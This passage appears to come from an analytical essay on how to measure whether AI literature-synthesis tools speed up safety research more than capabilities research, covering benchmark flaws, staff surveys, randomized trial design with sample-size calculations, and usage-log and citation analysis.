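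Another weakness of R-Judge's official score, F1, is that a model could get 0.69 by always answering "unsafe". About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so that model would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.527. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored below 0.69, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Small samples can mislead too. Across seven models, safety scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, had a correlation of −0.64, suggesting a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Benchmark scores could therefore support almost any account of differential progress unless researchers choose the metric beforehand and test many models. Even then, scores could improve because of more money or staff rather than better research tools.

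### Five ways to compare the two kinds of research

Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of each metric. The last column gives the closest published evidence.

| Metric | Feasibility | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on research tasks | high | separate tests for each kind of research, in different units |
| Trials with and without AI | moderate | trials with programmers |
| Staff surveys | high | company-wide estimates of productivity |
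| Headcount and performance | moderate to high | partial headcounts from public sources |
| Researchers' time | moderate | self-reports and records of what agents do |

Tests on research tasks are the easiest to repeat, because an evaluator can run each new model on the same safety and capabilities tasks. Tests of both kinds exist, but they use different measures. TasteVal reports how much less computing power a model needs than an expert, while Anthropic's alignment experiments report how much of a gap agents closed. A compute multiplier of 2.3 therefore can't be compared directly with closing 65% of a gap. Estimating how long a good researcher would need to match each result would give both a common unit.

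Chan and colleagues also want more tests of safety work, such as interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Tests stop being useful once models reach the top score, as they have on CORE-Bench. If models reach the top score on a capabilities test but can still improve on a safety test, safety research will seem to be catching up even if it isn't.

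Tests like these usually have agents working alone, whereas most users of a literature tool are people. Trials can compare people's work with and without AI, but experts are expensive and their skills vary. METR's trials with developers used programming tasks and didn't compare research fields. No published trial appears to have compared safety researchers with capabilities researchers.

A staff survey is the easiest of the five to start. Chan and colleagues suggest asking how many hours a week AI saves on each type of task, including literature review, and comparing teams. A company could get a first estimate of the missing quantity by adding one question.

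The estimate would be rough. Suppose 20 safety researchers and 40 capabilities researchers answer, and their answers typically vary by a factor of about 1.6 either way. The survey would reliably detect a difference only if one group's average gain were at least about 1.5 times the other's. Mistakes also matter more in small samples. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative answer.

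Safety teams could also report smaller gains than capabilities teams even if the true gains were equal. METR's staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their productivity in its trial, reported the smallest gains in its survey. Safety teams are probably more familiar with the trial's result than most. Asking managers, as METR recommends, wouldn't entirely remove this bias because safety managers have read the same studies.

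Headcount alone is weak evidence of how much a team gains from AI, because a team may shrink when AI does its work or grow when AI makes each person more valuable. Chan and colleagues would combine it with measures of performance such as salaries, compute budgets or completed goals. A growing gap between the best and worst performers could mean that some people are gaining much more from AI than others. But safety and capabilities teams have different goals, and a bigger compute budget doesn't make someone a better researcher. Headcount is more useful for converting a proportional gain into the number of extra researchers it is worth.

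Time records would show what share of the week each group spends reading, which is the missing input to Amdahl's law. Chan and colleagues propose software that recognizes what is on a researcher's screen and sorts it into activities, including literature review. Nobody had written this software as of March 2026, and employees may not want their employer to watch their screens. The software would also miss time spent reading printed papers or thinking about a paper away from the screen.

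Anthropic and OpenAI now publish some of the kinds of figures that Chan and colleagues wanted. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) lists measures of productivity, AI's role in development, task success and human intervention, but no comparison between safety teams and others. Anthropic has also applied Epoch AI's scale of automation to its own research. It reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August 2026, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Bodkin and colleagues add that neither company has said what value of any metric would make it limit its work.

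The pace of progress itself is even harder to compare. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. If an estimate for safety research were equally uncertain, the ratio between the two would be of very little use.

### A trial of a literature-synthesis tool

A randomized trial is the best way to find out what one kind of tool contributes. The organizers would give safety and capabilities researchers several literature tasks from their own field and decide at random, for each task, whether the researcher may use the tool. Each person would do some tasks with it and some without, so the comparison wouldn't depend on whether the better researchers happened to get access.

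One capabilities task might be to find out which designs for sparse attention still work in large models and recommend one to test. A matching safety task might be to find out which methods of detecting deception still work on models they weren't developed for and recommend one to test. The organizers could match such pairs by the number and age of the relevant papers and by how long experts expect each task to take.

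However, close matching removes some of the real difference between the fields. If safety papers are more scattered and their results harder to check, those differences may change how much an agent helps safety researchers. The trial should therefore also include a random sample of questions that people in each field needed to answer in the previous month.

The trial's purpose determines which other tools researchers may use when they work without the one being tested. If they can still use ordinary chatbots, the trial measures what one more product adds, which is what Elicit would need to know. If they can use only a search engine, it measures what AI synthesis as a whole adds, which matters more for forecasts of AI progress. Some people may refuse to work without AI or withhold tasks, as developers in METR's research did, so the organizers should choose the tasks and record every refusal.

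Two experts would grade each answer without knowing whether the researcher had used the tool. All answers would have the same format and length limit, since the graders might otherwise recognize the tool's style or favour longer reports. They would check that each answer includes the most important papers, describes them accurately and justifies its recommendation well. An inadequate answer would go back to the researcher with the clock still running, and the result would be the total time needed to reach an acceptable one.

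Six months or a year later, the organizers would ask the researchers what they did with the answers, whether an overlooked paper had turned up, and whether the recommended experiment worked. For a random subset, the organizers could also run one of the experiments the researcher rejected, since the recommendation is only useful if it beats the alternative. Safety research probably needs a longer follow-up because its errors are harder to notice.

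### How many tasks the trial needs

Research tasks vary so much in length that a small trial could easily miss a large effect. The natural logarithm of completion time is a convenient measure because equal percentage changes in time have equal size on this scale. If its standard deviation is 0.8, about two-thirds of tasks take between 0.45 and 2.2 times as long as a typical one.

The trial has four equal groups of tasks: safety with and without the tool, and capabilities with and without it. If there are *N* tasks in total and *σ* is the standard deviation, each group has *N*/4 tasks, and the variance of its average is 4*σ*²/*N*. The comparison between the fields uses all four averages, so its variance is 16*σ*²/*N*. This gives:

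*N* = 16 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² ÷ (ln *r*)²

Here *r* is the ratio between the two speed-ups. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

Measuring the overall speed-up takes only two averages, each from *N*/2 tasks. Its variance is 4*σ*²/*N*, so the trial needs only a quarter as many tasks to detect an overall speed-up of the same size:

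| Ratio to detect | Tasks for a difference between fields | Tasks for an overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 490 | 120 |
| 1.25 | 1,600 | 400 |
| 1.15 | 4,100 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | 8,800 | 2,200 |

If each task takes two hours and experts earn $150 an hour, 490 tasks would cost about $147,000 in wages and 8,800 would cost about $2.6 million. A large AI company or foundation could easily afford the smaller trial, but it would still have to recruit as many safety researchers as capabilities researchers, and the safety field is much smaller.

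If a fifth of the tasks in each group carry the wrong label, detecting a true ratio of 1.5 takes about 1,360 tasks instead of 490. Researchers differ in how much the tool helps them, which raises the number too. If the standard deviation of their personal speed-ups is 0.3 on the log scale, a trial with 20 people from each field needs about 860 tasks. With so few people, no number of tasks would be enough to detect a ratio of 1.1 reliably. Better matching and adjustment for each task's expected length could reduce the remaining variation. Lowering its standard deviation from 0.8 to 0.5 would cut the basic requirement from 490 tasks to about 190.

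A trial of 490 tasks that found no difference wouldn't show that the gains were equal. Even if its best estimate were a ratio of exactly 1, the 95% interval would run from about 0.75 to 1.33.

Equal gains on reading tasks could also produce unequal gains in research. In the earlier example, reading five times as fast raised safety researchers' output by 25% and capabilities researchers' by about 9%, because safety researchers spend more of their time reading. The trial would correctly show a ratio of 1 for reading, but the ratio for research output would be about 1.15. A trial of whole projects would measure this difference directly, but it would need about 4,100 projects. One expert's attempt cost $9,123 in TasteVal, and at that rate the trial would cost more than $37 million. A reading trial combined with time records would cost far less.

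### Usage logs, papers and citations

A company that already runs a literature tool has thousands of real queries, which it can sort by topic without slowing anyone's work. Anthropic and OpenAI have shown that AI can classify logs on a large scale. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 coding sessions from about 235,000 people. Its June 2026 report on economic uses of Claude introduced a classifier that labels each conversation's output. OpenAI has sorted its researchers' agent use with Epoch AI's list of research tasks.

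Epoch AI organized that list by stage of research, so an experiment on deception and one on sparse attention fall in the same category. A company would need a second label to record the purpose of the work. When a topic is rare, most of the queries a classifier assigns to it can be wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 queries concern safety, and a classifier finds 90 of them but also mislabels 5% of the rest as safety. It would mark 585 queries as safety, and 495 of those would be wrong. Someone would have to check a sample by hand before drawing any conclusion from a trend.

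Even perfectly labelled logs measure use rather than benefit. Anthropic's 2025 study of its own staff broke down coding-agent use by team. The team that trains the base models used it mostly to build new features, often for extra experiments, while the alignment and safety team used it more than most teams did for charts and other displays. Anthropic also surveyed staff about productivity but didn't publish those answers by team. Such a breakdown would have been very imprecise anyway, because Anthropic recruited nearly half of the respondents through direct messages to 20 teams, which yielded an average of about three people per team.

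Public code contains traces of AI use that outsiders can count. Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 software repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI. On average, the share of proposed code changes with visible AI involvement rose from 3.0% in the last quarter of 2025 to 16.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Researchers could label each repository as safety or capabilities work and compare the two trends. But the traces don't include AI use that programmers leave unrecorded, and teams differ in how carefully they record it. The traces also don't show which papers the programmers read or how they read them.

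Statements about AI use in papers have similar weaknesses. Some authors mention every use and others mention none, and a statement that AI "assisted with the manuscript" could mean that it reviewed the literature or that it corrected spelling. If safety researchers disclose more conscientiously than others, they will appear to use AI more. Conferences could make the statements more informative by asking separately about literature search, ideas, code and writing.

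Citations could show whether researchers are reading differently. If synthesis tools help, papers might cite new work sooner and draw more on neighbouring fields. One could compare how much safety and capabilities papers changed in these ways after early 2025, when OpenAI launched deep research. But papers can also receive their first citation sooner because the field is publishing more of them. Agents may add references that no author has read, and citation databases often miss the forum posts where some safety work appears. Coding agents and better models also arrived in the same period, so even a clear difference would be hard to attribute to synthesis tools.

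No published data isolates the effect of literature-synthesis tools on safety research or capabilities research, so the two effects can't yet be compared. A provider could get closer to measuring them by giving a random half of its machine-learning users a much larger allowance of reports for six months, then comparing what the safety and capabilities researchers in each half published and how they rated the help. The provider would need thousands of participants to detect a modest difference, but for a product with hundreds of thousands of users, that may be easier than recruiting 40 experts for a laboratory trial.
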